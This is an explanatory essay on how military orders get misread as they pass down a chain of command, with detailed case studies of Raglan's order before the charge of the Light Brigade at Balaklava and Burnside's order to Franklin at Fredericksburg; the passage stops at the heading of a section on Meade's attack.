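# How military orders are misread on their way down a chain of command, and what follows

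## How orders travel down a chain of command and how to tell whether one was misread

A military order is an instruction from a superior to a subordinate, given in speech, in writing or by signal. It passes down a chain of command, in which each commander answers to the one above. An army commander's decision may go through half a dozen people before a soldier acts on it, and any of them can change it. Occasionally the soldiers do something the commander never intended, even though everyone in the chain was trying to obey. The best-known case is the charge of the Light Brigade at Balaklava in 1854, when British cavalry attacked different guns from the ones their commander meant.

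Each level in the chain is an echelon. From the top, the echelons of a large land army run roughly army, corps, division, brigade, battalion, company, platoon and squad. Names and sizes vary by country and period, and armies change which echelon they rely on most. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance from its vice chief of staff, describes how the service restored the division as its principal tactical echelon. An order has to change at every echelon, so exact copying can't be the whole remedy for misreading. A corps commander ordered to take a ridge decides which division will attack which part and writes new orders, and the division commanders do the same for their brigades. By the time the order reaches a company, "take the ridge" has become "clear the farmhouse".

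Commanders also leave much of the writing to their staff, the officers who plan, draft and distribute orders for them. The British field marshal William Slim recalled that, of the dozens of orders sent out in his name during the Second World War, he personally drafted only the paragraph giving his intention. In September 1862 the Confederate general Robert E. Lee had his chief of staff, R. H. Chilton, write and distribute Special Orders 191, the plan for dividing Lee's army in Maryland, according to the National Park Service's *The Special Orders are Written*. An aide-de-camp, an officer who may speak in the general's name, often delivered the orders. Unlike a flag or a sheet of paper, an aide can answer questions about an order, but the answer may reflect the aide's own view rather than the general's.

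### What an order contains

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command, divides a standard order into five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and support), and command and signal (who is in charge and how to reach them). Each task should cover who, what, when, where and why. When something goes wrong, the parts worth checking are the task, the objective (the place or enemy force the task is aimed at), the purpose, the limits, and the freedom left to the recipient.

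Special Orders 191 has most of these in a few lines. General McLaws was to take a given route, seize Maryland Heights by Friday morning and try to capture the enemy at Harpers Ferry. The last task also explains why he was to seize the heights. Wedo and Salada, in *Using Communication Theory in the Analysis of Controversial Gettysburg Orders*, count it among the clear orders of the American Civil War. Every commander received the same text from the same source and could see what the others were to do.

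Limits are harder to write because they conflict with the task. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the American admiral Chester Nimitz told his carrier commanders to inflict as much damage as they could, but to avoid any action likely to lead to heavy losses of carriers and cruisers. Between them, these instructions could have justified almost any decision. The next day, Nimitz sent a letter telling the commanders to weigh them by the principle of "calculated risk", which he defined as not exposing their ships to a superior force without a good prospect of doing it greater damage.

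### How much to leave to the recipient

The recipient must carry out a peremptory order as given, but may judge whether or how to carry out a discretionary one. Nimitz's instruction to the garrison, "Hold MIDWAY," was peremptory. At Gettysburg in July 1863, the Union colonel Strong Vincent told Colonel Joshua Chamberlain to hold his ground "at all hazards" but did not say how. When Chamberlain's regiment had used most of its ammunition, it held the ground by charging downhill.

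Senders issue peremptory orders when they know something the recipient cannot see, or when other units will depend on the result for their safety. The drawback is that recipients cannot act on their better view of the ground. On the last day at Gettysburg, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Mudge received an order to attack a much stronger force. He confirmed the order with the messenger, called it murder, and attacked. Half the men in the two attacking regiments fell, including Mudge.

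Discretionary orders answer that problem. *Gettysburg Day One* (2014), a historian's blog essay otherwise critical of Lee's vagueness, defends them as a way to let subordinates exploit openings that nobody at headquarters could foresee. They usually depend on a qualifying phrase such as "if practicable", which may be a real condition or just politeness. Sometimes it is unclear whether an instruction is an order at all. In May 1861 Lee wrote to General Benjamin Huger about the weak defences of Craney Island, near Norfolk. He wished to "call your attention" to them and could not urge "too strongly the necessity" of improving them. Lee presumably wanted the work done, yet Huger could fairly have said that he had received advice. The blog post *Issuing orders* (2012), which reproduces the letter, treats it as an example of everything wrong with Lee's orders. One letter is thin support for so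 broad a criticism, and Special Orders 191 is evidence that Lee could be direct when he chose.

Commanders also choose whether to prescribe how a task is done, as they do in detailed orders. Under mission command, they tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave the method to them. This idea owes much to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. He held that no plan could be relied on past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so commanders should issue only the most essential orders and let the people on the spot settle the tactics. The U.S. Army illustrates mission command with Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman of 4 April 1864. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources, and beyond that proposed "simply to lay down the work it is desirable to have done". He did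 ask to see Sherman's plan, which Sherman sent within the week. In it, Sherman promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else, a duty that followed from Grant's wish to have all the armies work together.

There are also good reasons to give detailed orders. The U.S. Army recommends tighter control for air assaults, river crossings and breaches of obstacles, where many units must act together in a short time, and looser control for a pursuit. The right level of control can change within one operation. The flight and landing of an air assault need detailed orders, but the fight on the ground afterwards needs much less detail. In *Mission Command*, a review by a Canadian defence scientist, Stewart (2009) places armies along a range from detailed to loose control, with the Chinese and former Soviet armies near the detailed end and the Israeli and wartime German armies near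 the other. He sees little value in ranking command cultures, and adds that people without special training expect and prefer detailed direction, especially when the risk is high.

Mission command relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army asks for a paragraph at most, simple enough for soldiers two echelons down to remember. Stewart describes how the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues analyzed 35 intent statements from American brigade and battalion exercises in the early 1990s. Only eight gave the higher-level goals, and more than a third of the text described the plan, which the rest of the order already contained. Klein suspected that these problems arose partly because no division or corps took part in the exercises. Researchers have since run experiments on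 whether subordinates understand a commander's intent.

Officers have not always agreed on what mission command means. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* describes how, under the Army's earlier doctrine, senior leaders still expected to keep a good deal of control while their juniors looked forward to autonomy. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of its training and doctrine command, conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

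### Four causes

An order is ambiguous when its wording fits two or more actions. In June 1863 Lee wrote to his cavalry commander, Jeb Stuart, that Stuart could judge "whether you can pass around their army without hindrance". Some readers take this as permission to ride all the way around the Union army. Stuart did roughly that, and Lee went without his reports until the second day of Gettysburg. Wedo and Salada answer that Lee went on in the letter to require Stuart to move to the right flank of General Ewell's corps, whichever way he crossed the Potomac. They are persuasive about the destination, but Lee left the route open, and the long route kept Stuart away.

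Relay distortion is a change in an order's meaning that occurs while somebody copies, carries, signals or rewrites it, and it can happen even when the messenger is careful. On 2 July at Gettysburg, the Union commander, George Meade, told General Daniel Sickles to extend the line of the neighbouring corps and allowed him to choose his ground within those limits. Meade then sent his artillery chief, Henry Hunt, to help place the troops. Sickles moved his corps about three quarters of a mile forward, lost around 4,200 men, and afterwards claimed that Hunt had approved the move. Wedo and Salada put most of this down to Sickles's wilfulness, which is reasonable given how often Meade had repeated his instructions. But Meade had not told Hunt what the original order was, so Hunt could hardly correct Sickles for departing from it.

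An unstated assumption is something the sender takes for granted and leaves out of the order, but the recipient does not share. In 1911 two senior cadets at West Point ordered Dwight Eisenhower, then a first-year, to report to their room dressed in "blouse", the uniform jacket. He arrived in the jacket and no trousers, and pointed out that the order had not mentioned trousers. Eisenhower knew what they meant, but recipients in the field mostly don't know what the sender has left out.

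The fourth cause is that events overtake an order, so that it made sense when the commander gave it but no longer fits when the recipient can act. This can happen even when the recipient understands the order. On the same 2 July, Lee ordered General James Longstreet to attack along the Emmitsburg Road when no Union troops stood in the way. By the time Longstreet was ready, Sickles's corps had occupied the ground, and Longstreet had to attack in directions that were not in the plan. *Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study for the research organisation RAND, suggests that commanders can partly remedy this by passing down, along with the plan, the signs that would show it had failed. A subordinate who knows those signs has some basis for telling an outdated order from one that is merely unwelcome.

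### Judging a case afterwards

Wedo and Salada ask whether an order conveyed the sender's intention so that the recipient understood it, whether the recipient tried to carry it out, and whether the operation achieved what the sender wanted. By these criteria, some famous disasters did not result from misread orders. Longstreet understood Lee's order for Pickett's Charge on 3 July and carried it out, but the charge failed because the plan was bad.

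Their opening question is broad, though, and most disputes fall within it. It helps to separate what the sender meant, what the sender sent, what arrived, what the recipient understood and what the recipient did. In an invented case, a general has a brigade near a river crossing and supply wagons on the way.

| Stage | What happened | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meant | The brigade should guard the Alder bridge so that the wagons, due at noon, can cross. | |
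| Sent, 9:00 | "Secure the Alder bridge and deny it to the enemy, if possible before noon." | The general leaves out the wagons (unstated assumption). "Deny" fits both guarding and demolition (ambiguity). |
| Arrived, 10:15 | A staff captain's copy reads: "Deny the Alder bridge to the enemy before noon." | The captain has dropped "secure" and the hedge (relay distortion). |
| Understood | The brigade commander takes this as a peremptory order to destroy the bridge. | The copy points that way, and he knows nothing of any wagons. |
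| Done, 11:30 | His engineers blow up the bridge. | He does what he thinks the general ordered. |

Three people contributed to this. The general could have prevented it with six more words about the wagons. The captain made the wrong reading the more likely one. Wedo and Salada hold that a recipient who truly doesn't understand must ask, but the brigade commander thought he understood. Still, demolishing a bridge is hard to undo, and if headquarters was half an hour's ride away, he could have had an answer by 11:15 and still met the deadline.

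An investigator must separately ask whether the misreading mattered, and can't answer that from the wording of the order. If no enemy came near the bridge until evening, a correct reading would have brought the wagons across. If a far larger force reached the river at 11:45, the brigade would probably have lost the bridge and the wagons anyway. If enemy cavalry had captured the wagons at ten o'clock, the order was already out of date when it arrived, and the demolition may even have been the best available move. To decide between these, the investigator needs to know the enemy's strength, the distances and the time of day, and must then judge what would have happened if the order had been read correctly. That judgment can usually be only a probable one.

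### Why the evidence is difficult

In a hypothetical inquiry into the Alder bridge, the general testifies that he ordered the brigade to secure it, and the brigade commander testifies that his orders were to deny it to the enemy before noon. Both are telling the truth, and each account clears the man who gives it. If only the general's draft of the order survives, historians will conclude that the brigade commander disobeyed.

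Real records have worse gaps. According to Wedo and Salada, Lee gave campaign orders orally where he could after a copy of Special Orders 191 fell into Union hands. They call all the controversial Gettysburg orders oral, but their own list of those orders includes Lee's letters to Stuart. Nobody recorded Meade's first order to Sickles. Even a surviving written order may be incomplete. In the blog post *Issuing and receiving orders* (2012), a former American officer recalls colleagues who wrote orders hastily and counted on explaining them in person. Witnesses also die. Vincent was mortally wounded in the fight for the hill he had told Chamberlain to hold, and Mudge was killed in his attack.

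Those who survived had reputations to protect. After a defeat, a sender can claim that a subordinate misread a clear order, and the subordinate can claim that the order allowed what he did. Stuart reported that he had used the discretion Lee gave him, and Sickles maintained that there had been no orders to misinterpret. Staff officers also defended themselves, though more quietly. Walter Taylor of Lee's staff noted in his memoirs that he had not been present to supervise the issue of Special Orders 191, the order that went astray. That may well be true, but he also had an interest in saying so.

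Wedo and Salada offer a kinder explanation than lying. In what they call selective perception, a recipient under pressure unconsciously takes in the part of a message he is inclined to hear. This surely happens, but years later it looks the same as an excuse, and they admit that the line between the two can be very fine. They also complain that some historians set out to absolve a favourite general, so later books don't necessarily correct the memoirs.

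The best way to check whether an order was misread is to compare testimony with records made at the time. Hoffman and Hoffman did this for a single soldier, comparing Howard Hoffman's memories of the Second World War with after-action reports, official journals and the recollections of men who had served with him. For a disputed order, the most useful document is one that someone wrote before knowing the result or expecting a dispute. On 22 June 1863, more than a week before the Battle of Gettysburg, Lee wrote to Ewell that he had directed Stuart to cross the Potomac and take position on Ewell's right. Lee had nothing to excuse yet, so the letter is strong evidence of what he meant. It is not evidence of what Stuart understood, because Stuart would not have seen it.

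## Naming the objective: Raglan's fourth order at Balaklava, 1854

The charge of the Light Brigade is better documented than the quarrels over Gettysburg. The officer who received the disputed order kept it. He and Raglan never agreed on what it meant, and within five months both had argued their case in letters that went before Parliament.

In October 1854 Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire were at war with Russia and were besieging its naval base at Sevastopol, in the Crimea. The British drew their supplies from the port of Balaklava, which a Russian force attacked on 25 October. Lord Raglan commanded the British army, and Lord Lucan commanded its cavalry division, which had a Heavy Brigade and a Light Brigade. Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade, was Lucan's brother-in-law, and the two men loathed each other, according to Patrick Mercer's *The Battle of Balaklava in Perspective*.

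### What each commander could see

A line of low hills, the Causeway Heights, splits the plain above Balaklava into north and south valleys. The British had dug six small forts, or redoubts, along these hills and placed naval guns and Turkish garrisons in them. Early that morning the Russians took four of the forts and nine guns, by Lucan's count.

Raglan was watching from the Sapouné Ridge, high above the western end of the plain. In *The Charge of the Light Brigade*, the historian Saul David describes standing there and seeing the whole battlefield, where the Causeway Heights looked like little more than a slight rise. He also went to the approximate spot where Lucan received his orders, on a knoll between the two valleys, and concluded that rising ground would have hidden the captured redoubts from Lucan. But a Russian battery was in plain view at the far end of the north valley, and there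 were more Russian guns and riflemen on both sides.

### The first three orders

Raglan's first order moved the cavalry "to left of second line of redoubts". "Left" depends on which way the reader is facing, but Lucan seems to have understood it. He told the House of Lords in March 1855 that he disliked the order because it took him away from a good position for attacking the Russians' flank (Hansard, *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*). Soon after giving this order, Raglan sent eight squadrons of heavy cavalry back towards Balaklava to steady some Turkish troops. On the way they met a much larger body of Russian cavalry, charged it and drove it off.

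Raglan wanted to follow up this success, and at about ten o'clock he sent a third order. The original, which Lucan held up in the Lords, began, "Cavalry to advance and take advantage of any opportunity to recover the heights." Raglan promised support from infantry "which have been ordered. Advance on two fronts." He quoted the order differently in a letter to the Minister for War on 16 December, which survives in Dickens Journals Online's *Narrative of Parliament and Politics*. In that version, the infantry "has been ordered to advance on two fronts". Lucan complained that without the full stop and the capital A, the infantry were to advance on two fronts instead of the cavalry. He didn't mention that the letter also added the word "to". He conceded that the mistake might have been in the copy he had given Raglan.

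This miscopying was relay distortion, but it probably happened weeks after the battle, in which case it can't have caused the charge. The correct text doesn't help Lucan much either, because in it Raglan tells the cavalry twice to advance. The miscopied version would have given Lucan a better reason to wait for the infantry, because in it they are advancing too.

The main difficulty was that neither version makes clear whether the cavalry or the infantry should go first. Raglan meant the cavalry to advance with the infantry following. Lucan moved his brigades forward and then waited, because he supposed that the infantry would storm the redoubts and his cavalry would cut off the retreat. That was a sensible way to use cavalry, which can do little against a fort. According to a newspaper report of the time, in the NCSE archive of Victorian periodicals, one infantry division left its camp only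 at ten and another took up position at 10:40. Lucan said that neither had orders to support him. He also pointed out that Raglan could see him waiting and could have sent an aide to correct him.

### The words of the fourth order

At about 10:40 one of Raglan's staff called out that the Russians were going to take away the guns. According to David, Raglan looked through his telescope and saw horses and lasso tackle at the redoubts. He dictated an order, which General Richard Airey, the quartermaster general, signed. The order, written in pencil, told Lucan's cavalry to "advance rapidly to the front, follow the enemy" in an attempt to stop them "carrying away the guns". It added that horse artillery "may accompany" and that French cavalry "is on your left", and ended with the word "Immediate".

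All this made sense on the ridge, but several of the phrases had no fixed meaning in the valley.

| Words in the order | What Raglan apparently had in view | What they could mean to Lucan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the front" | Forward, along the Causeway Heights | Straight ahead, down the north valley |
| "follow the enemy" | Harass the Russians as they left the redoubts | Advance on an army that was standing still |
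| "the guns" | British naval guns in the redoubts | The Russian battery, or British guns that the Russians had already hauled off |
| "on your left" | The position of an ally | A sign that the French would join in a combined attack |

Raglan assumed, without saying so, that Lucan could see what he saw. David suggests that Raglan could have made the order more precise by mentioning the Heights. Raglan was clearer in the dispatch he wrote three days later, which the government published in its official newspaper, The Gazette. He wrote that Lucan was to follow the enemy "in their retreat", a phrase that does not appear in the order.

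Some people thought the order clear enough without a named objective. Henry Berkeley, a member of Parliament who wanted Lucan court-martialled, argued in the Commons that nobody can follow a man who isn't running away. According to Hansard, he also could not believe that Raglan meant a troop of six-pounders to take on the whole Russian artillery. These are good reasons to think Raglan did not mean the battery. But as Lucan's relative Lord Elcho replied, nobody had yet explained what the order did mean. A commander who sees no retreating enemy can infer little else from the word "follow" than that something is wrong.

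### How Nolan and Lucan passed it on

Airey's aide-de-camp, Captain Louis Nolan, carried the order down. Nolan was a superb horseman who had written a well-known book on cavalry, and he despised Lucan's caution. The National Army Museum's *In Their Own Words* describes his campaign journal, in which he complained that Lucan had failed to attack at the Battle of the Alma a month earlier. According to Lucan, Airey told him that he had first given Nolan the instructions aloud, and wrote them down only as Nolan was turning his horse to leave. If so, Nolan may have known more than was on the paper.

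Lucan read the order and objected that such an attack would be useless and dangerous. Nolan answered that Raglan had ordered the cavalry to attack immediately. The written order did not contain the word "attack". Lucan asked where, and what he was to do. According to Lucan's letter of protest to Raglan, which Lucan read to the Lords and which Hansard prints, Nolan pointed to the far end of the valley and said, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns." David thinks that Nolan waved vaguely towards the redoubts. Lucan is the main witness to where Nolan pointed, and his defence depended on Nolan having pointed down the valley.

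The Queen's Regulations also supported Lucan. They required officers to obey an order from an aide-de-camp "with the same readiness as if delivered personally" by the aide's general. Lucan told the Lords that this was why generals chose educated officers for the job instead of ordinary troopers. But the same sentence of the regulations required aides to deliver orders "in the plainest terms", and Nolan had hardly done that. The Duke of Richmond, who had been an aide to Wellington, accepted that Lucan was bound to obey an aide. Richmond said he would still have followed the written order and sent Nolan back to his general, because he saw no use in a written order if the spoken one was what counted.

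The two orders did not plainly contradict each other, though Richmond's question is fair. "Advance" could be read as "attack", and Nolan had just come from the people who wrote the order.

Lucan then rode over to Cardigan, who pointed out that Russian artillery and riflemen covered the hills on both sides of the valley. Lucan replied that he could not help that, because these were Raglan's "positive orders". He did not show Cardigan the written order. Lucan later wrote that he had told Cardigan to advance, but Cardigan told the Lords that Lucan had ordered him to attack the battery in the valley. If Cardigan was right, the order he received no longer mentioned the retreating enemy or the stolen guns, and it specified a target that Raglan never chose.

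### The charge and its cost

The Light Brigade set off at 11:10 and was soon under fire from three sides. Nolan, who had got permission to ride with one of the regiments, galloped out in front shouting and waving his sword, and a shell killed him almost at once. He may have realised the mistake and tried to turn the brigade towards the redoubts, or he may have been urging it on. Anyone watching could not have told from the direction of the advance whether the brigade was heading for the redoubts or the battery at the end of the valley, because in Cecil Woodham-Smith's account, part of which is on The Victorian Web, the route to both was the same for the first few hundred yards. Russian infantry pulled back from two of the redoubts, expecting the charge to come there. The brigade went on to the end of the valley, cut down gunners in the battery, fought the cavalry behind it and rode back through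 the fire.

Counts of the losses differ widely. The National Army Museum gives 260 killed, wounded or captured out of 673 men. David gives a total of 344 out of about 676, with 107 killed, 187 wounded and 50 missing. Cardigan spoke of 26 officers and 276 men killed and wounded. Berkeley took a similar total as deaths alone, telling the Commons that 300 soldiers had been killed.

One reason is that only 195 men were still mounted when the brigade first formed up again. Others came in later, so anyone who treated the rest as casualties counted too many. Some totals include prisoners and missing men and others don't, but that can't explain the museum's low figure, which includes the captured. Raglan sent home an official return, but it covers 22 to 26 October and not the charge alone. The Independent reported the historian A. D. Harvey's argument that the losses were smaller than the charge's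 reputation suggests, and that the charge put an active battery of eight guns out of action, though Raglan had not asked for that.

### Raglan's case and Lucan's

By Lucan's account, Raglan told him that evening, "You have lost the light brigade," and said that a lieutenant general should have used his discretion. In his dispatch, Raglan attributed the charge to "some misconception" of the instruction to advance. In his letter of 16 December, he called the fourth order a repetition of the earlier one to recover the heights, and said Lucan would have known where to go if he had read that earlier order attentively. Raglan added that the word "attack" did not appear in Airey's note, and that nothing in it obliged Lucan to attack "at all hazards".

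Lucan maintained that the fourth order was new, separate and peremptory. He said that neither Raglan nor Airey had ever told him it continued the third, even when Airey came to his tent two days after the battle. The wording supports him, since the fourth order doesn't mention heights, redoubts or infantry. It didn't contain the word "attack", but Lucan asked whether his men were supposed to reach the enemy and then "halt with our hands in our pockets". He also had no good grounds for refusing the order, because Raglan was high up with every battery in view and could see more than he could.

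Lucan's friends in Parliament made Raglan look worse on the question of discretion. Elcho reported that after the Alma Lucan had asked for less peremptory orders, warning that he would otherwise carry them out as a subaltern would. Lord Derby observed that Lucan had drawn one complaint for using his judgment on the third order and another for obeying the fourth. The Duke of Newcastle, who had been Minister for War, objected that Raglan had never complained of disobedience. But Raglan had written that Lucan did not attend to the third order, and Lucan may understandably have read that as a charge of disobedience.

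Lucan's own report of 27 October, which the Gazette printed with Raglan's dispatch, weakens his case. He wrote that his instructions were to prevent the enemy carrying off the guns "lost by the Turkish troops in the morning". So he knew two days after the charge which guns Raglan had meant, though he could have learned this from Raglan on the evening of the battle. But he also told the Lords that he had asked Nolan what guns he was to "recover", and that Nolan had pointed the way the Russians would have taken them. This suggests that he understood from the start that Raglan wanted the British guns back, and was mistaken about where they were. It would also explain how he could say that neither enemy nor guns were in sight, when Cardigan said that the whole Light Brigade had been able to see the battery for at least twenty minutes.

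Lucan also insisted that the Russians never moved the guns that day. If he was right, Raglan based the order on a false impression, though that would not change what he meant by it.

Lucan lost his command over the word "misconception". He wrote to Raglan to protest on 30 November and would not withdraw the letter. The government recalled him in January 1855, on the ground that an army commander and his cavalry general had to be on good terms. He asked for a court-martial, but the authorities refused, saying that they could find no precedent and that Raglan had in effect forgiven any offence by keeping him in command. Berkeley and Elcho then jointly asked the Commons for a court-martial, one to call Lucan to account and the other to clear him. Without a court-martial, Lucan made his defence in a speech, and neither Raglan nor Airey was there to answer questions about it.

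### The case against Nolan

Blame fell early on Nolan, the dead messenger. A press report of November 1854, now on Dickens Journals Online, read "Nobody ordered the attack: yet an order was given" and went on to mention a mistake or indiscretion by Nolan. In a letter that came to light only recently, Lieutenant Frederick Maxse of Raglan's staff wrote that he had seen Nolan gallop off "anxious & determined to make him [Lucan] do something with the cavalry". He added that all the cavalry blamed Nolan and called his tone almost taunting. On this evidence, David concludes that Nolan bears the chief responsibility if he turned a mere show of force into an attack.

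Maxse is a good witness to Nolan's mood, and his account fits Nolan's own journal. But he did not hear the conversation with Lucan and worked for the man who had sent the order, so he is a poor witness to what was said. The cavalry did not all agree, either. One officer of the division, whom the National Army Museum quotes, wrote in December that the order was given without thought, "conveyed by a fool", and carried out by a man too weak to refuse it. Lord George Paget, who rode in the charge, also spreads the blame in *The Light Cavalry Brigade in the Crimea*. He thought Nolan the chief cause of the charge, but faulted Airey for choosing him when another aide was available who was more likely to know Raglan's mind.

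*'Cowardice' Jibe By Cossacks Led To Fatal Charge* (Leonard, 2004) reports Hugh Small's argument, in *The Battle of Balaclava*, that the cavalrymen wanted revenge on Cossacks who had jeered at them a month before, and that their commanders launched the attack to keep them happy. Small rejects the idea that the men were unthinking victims of a blunder. He points out that they rode faster than regulations allowed and galloped straight through the guns to get at the Cossacks. A survivor also wrote of "chaff about the cavalry being afraid of the Cossacks". A desire for revenge may well explain how the men rode, but it does not explain the decision to send them, since Lucan and Cardigan both objected, and Cardigan said he would never have thought of such an attack without orders.

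### Whether the right target would have been better

Even a correct reading of the order might have led to a bad result. David thinks the fourth order was probably unnecessary, because the naval guns had been spiked (their firing holes were blocked, so they could not fire) and the infantry had nearly arrived. The cavalry would have lost men even in a show of force along the Causeway Heights, where Paget thought the broken ground would put them at a great disadvantage. A later mathematical model of the battle suggests that they would have lost more men in a charge at the redoubts than in the charge down the valley.

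That comparison may be unfair to Raglan. By David's account, he wanted the cavalry to hurry the Russians along, not to storm anything. The Russian infantry fell back from two redoubts when they thought the brigade was coming for them. Lucan could also have stopped a limited advance along the hills if it went badly, but he could not stop the attack once the brigade was at the end of a valley more than a mile long.

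### The question Lucan did not press

Paget wrote that Lucan should have told Nolan to calm down and then asked him, "Which, do you believe, are the guns that I am ordered to attack?" He was sure that even Nolan would have answered properly, and that the answer would have prevented the disaster. He was a little too confident, since he also doubted that anyone had briefed Nolan. But Nolan had come straight from the ridge, and if he had admitted that he didn't know, Lucan would have had a reason to check with Raglan. A read-back, in which Lucan named the battery as his objective and waited for Nolan to agree, would have worked just as well.

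Sending back to Raglan for clarification was risky. Nolan had taken up to fifteen minutes to come down, the order was marked "Immediate", and Lucan believed that the French were moving too. Elcho reminded the Commons of Lord George Sackville, who received two seemingly conflicting orders at Minden in 1759 and rode to his commander to ask which he meant. A court-martial convicted him of disobedience. Another member replied that Sackville's real offence was cowardice, of which nobody suspected Lucan. Lucan could instead have asked Nolan once more, which would have taken a few seconds.

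Lucan had asked Nolan what to attack, and where. He told the Lords that they would understand his tone, since he already thought the order absurd. He was protesting more than enquiring, and Nolan answered in the same spirit. David and Paget both think Lucan then let his temper get the better of him. Lucan denied that Nolan's manner had influenced him and said he had acted from duty. There is probably some truth in both accounts. Lucan also believed that Raglan could see the whole field, so an order that looked absurd from the valley might still have had a good reason.

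## Stating the size and purpose of an attack: Burnside's order to Franklin, 1862

In 1862, during the American Civil War, the Union general William Franklin received an order from his commander, Ambrose Burnside, that he thought contradictory. Lucan could check an order only by sending a rider back up to the ridge, but Franklin had a telegraph station a third of a mile away with a line to Burnside's headquarters. He did not ask for clarification, and attacked with a fraction of his troops. The two men later disagreed about how large an attack the order had called for.

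Burnside had led the Army of the Potomac for about a month when he brought it to Fredericksburg, Virginia, in December 1862. He planned to cross the Rappahannock River there and march on Richmond. Lee's Confederate army held a ridge behind the town, with Longstreet at one end of the line and Stonewall Jackson at the other, near Hamilton's Crossing to the south. The historian Andrew Bledsoe, in The Civil War Monitor's *Failure at Fredericksburg*, describes Longstreet's end, which had a sunken road and a stone wall, as formidable and Jackson's as less so. Burnside had grouped his corps into three "grand divisions". Edwin Sumner's faced Longstreet, Franklin's faced Jackson, and Joseph Hooker's was to support the other two.

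### The conversation on 12 December

Burnside visited Franklin at five in the afternoon, when Franklin's troops were already over the river and in line. Franklin's two corps commanders, William Smith and John Reynolds, were there too. In his published reply (1863) to the congressional committee that blamed him, Franklin wrote that he had urged an attack at daylight by at least 30,000 men. He told Burnside that this would require two of Hooker's divisions to cross during the night, and that he needed his orders early so that he could place his troops in the dark. Burnside left at about six, having said that the orders would come in two or three hours.

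According to Bledsoe, all three generals thought Burnside had accepted the plan. Smith and Reynolds were not neutral witnesses, because they served under Franklin and had backed his proposal. The story that grew out of Franklin's reply also goes further than the reply itself, in which he wrote that he had "strongly advised" the attack, not that Burnside had agreed to it.

At midnight Franklin sent an aide to ask for the orders and heard that headquarters was preparing them and would send them at once, but none came that night. Burnside reported that he was out visiting his commands until after midnight and prepared the orders some time before daylight. Franklin's order is timed 5:55 a.m. and reached him at about 7:30, when Hooker's two divisions were still on the far bank.

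### The order, phrase by phrase

James Hardie, a general on Burnside's staff and a West Point classmate of Franklin's, carried the order over icy roads. The text is in the War Department's *Official Records*, Series I, Volume XXI. Burnside began by telling Franklin to keep his "whole command" in position for "a rapid movement down the old Richmond road". This sounds like preparation for a main attack, since a probe would hardly need so many men ready to follow it, but Burnside was also telling Franklin not to commit most of them yet.

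Franklin was then to send out "a division at least" at once. He could have sent five divisions without disobeying the order, but a minimum also suggests the scale the sender has in mind. A general who had expected the night before to attack with 30,000 men, and who read "a division" in the morning, could reasonably suppose that the plan had shrunk.

The division was to "seize, if possible" the height near Captain Hamilton's house. Bledsoe considers "seize" weaker than "carry", the usual word at the time for a major assault. Burnside probably did not choose the verb with such care, because in his report he wrote of both seizing and carrying this hill. The hedge "if possible" probably did more to make the attack sound tentative. Franklin was also to keep the division "well supported and its line of retreat open", which suggests both a serious fight and a possible early return.

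Burnside did give some purpose for the attack. He hoped that holding this height, together with two others behind the town, would force the enemy off the ridge, but he did not say how. In his report, he explained that he had learned of a new road the Confederates had built behind the ridge to connect the two ends of their line. If Franklin took a point on it near Hamilton's, the rest of his force could go down the Richmond road and get behind Lee. Sumner would attack only when Franklin was about to succeed. Burnside's order to Franklin mentioned neither the new road nor Sumner's wait. Burnside gave Sumner the instruction to wait in a separate order, and promised Franklin a copy "very soon".

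Franklin decided that Burnside wanted "an armed observation" to find out how strong the enemy was, with a main attack by the whole command to follow. His best argument was that Burnside had written of keeping his two attacking columns far apart so that they would not collide in the fog. Columns can collide only if both are moving, so Franklin concluded that he and Sumner were to make small attacks at the same time. The remark is good evidence against the sequence Burnside later described, but weaker evidence that he wanted an observation, because troops sent only to observe an enemy don't need to take and hold a hill.

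NPS History's *The Battle of Fredericksburg* suggests that Burnside wanted one division to surprise the guns on the hill under cover of the fog, and the rest of Franklin's men to follow once they could see. This reading fits more of the order's text. Franklin also expected two stages, so the two readings are closer than the quarrel suggests. The order left unclear who would start the second stage. Franklin was to keep his command ready to move "as soon as the fog lifts", which could mean that he should move then or that he should expect word then, and he waited for word.

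In his report Burnside called the object of the order "clear". He paraphrased it as directing Franklin to send "a column of attack", with a division at least "in the lead", but neither phrase is in the order. Raglan had made his own order sound clearer in much the same way, by adding "in their retreat" when he paraphrased it.

Burnside gave Sumner a similar minimum, "a division or more", but five divisions joined in Sumner's attack. The difference may be that Burnside had arranged to meet Sumner at his headquarters that morning and could tell him in person what he wanted, while Franklin had only the written order and Hardie.

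Franklin may not have based his decision on the written order. In his battle report, he wrote that Hardie arrived at about 7:45 and explained Burnside's plans aloud, and that the written order came after eight, when he had already told Reynolds to attack. In his later reply, he said he received the order at 7:30 and did not mention the explanation. Hardie's first dispatch, timed 7:40, already named the division that would attack, which fits the reply's timing better. But if Hardie did explain the plan first, his explanation, which nobody recorded, mattered more than any phrase in the order.

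### The lost night and the wrong road

The delay deprived Franklin of the night he had wanted for forming his columns. In his battle report he explained that Smith's corps was already in line when the order came, and that moving it then would have been risky and slow. So he gave the job to Reynolds's three divisions, which he thought enough for "the spirit of the order". His explanation is a fair reason for not using Smith at eight o'clock but a poor one for holding him back the rest of the morning, since the main assault did not begin until about one.

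Neither general knew the roads well. Two days earlier, Burnside had told Franklin to move down the old Richmond road "in the direction of the railroad", but that road ran parallel to the railroad along the whole front. NPS History infers that Burnside had confused it with the Mine Road, a turning that crossed the tracks at Hamilton's. Franklin took an earlier turning, a farm lane level with the Smithfield plantation, although the order specified a route below Smithfield. The lane led straight into Jackson's infantry. On the route Burnside probably meant, the division would have met exhausted Confederates who had just arrived. Hardie noticed nothing wrong, and reported at 12:05 that the troops were advancing in the direction Burnside had prescribed.

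### Meade's attack

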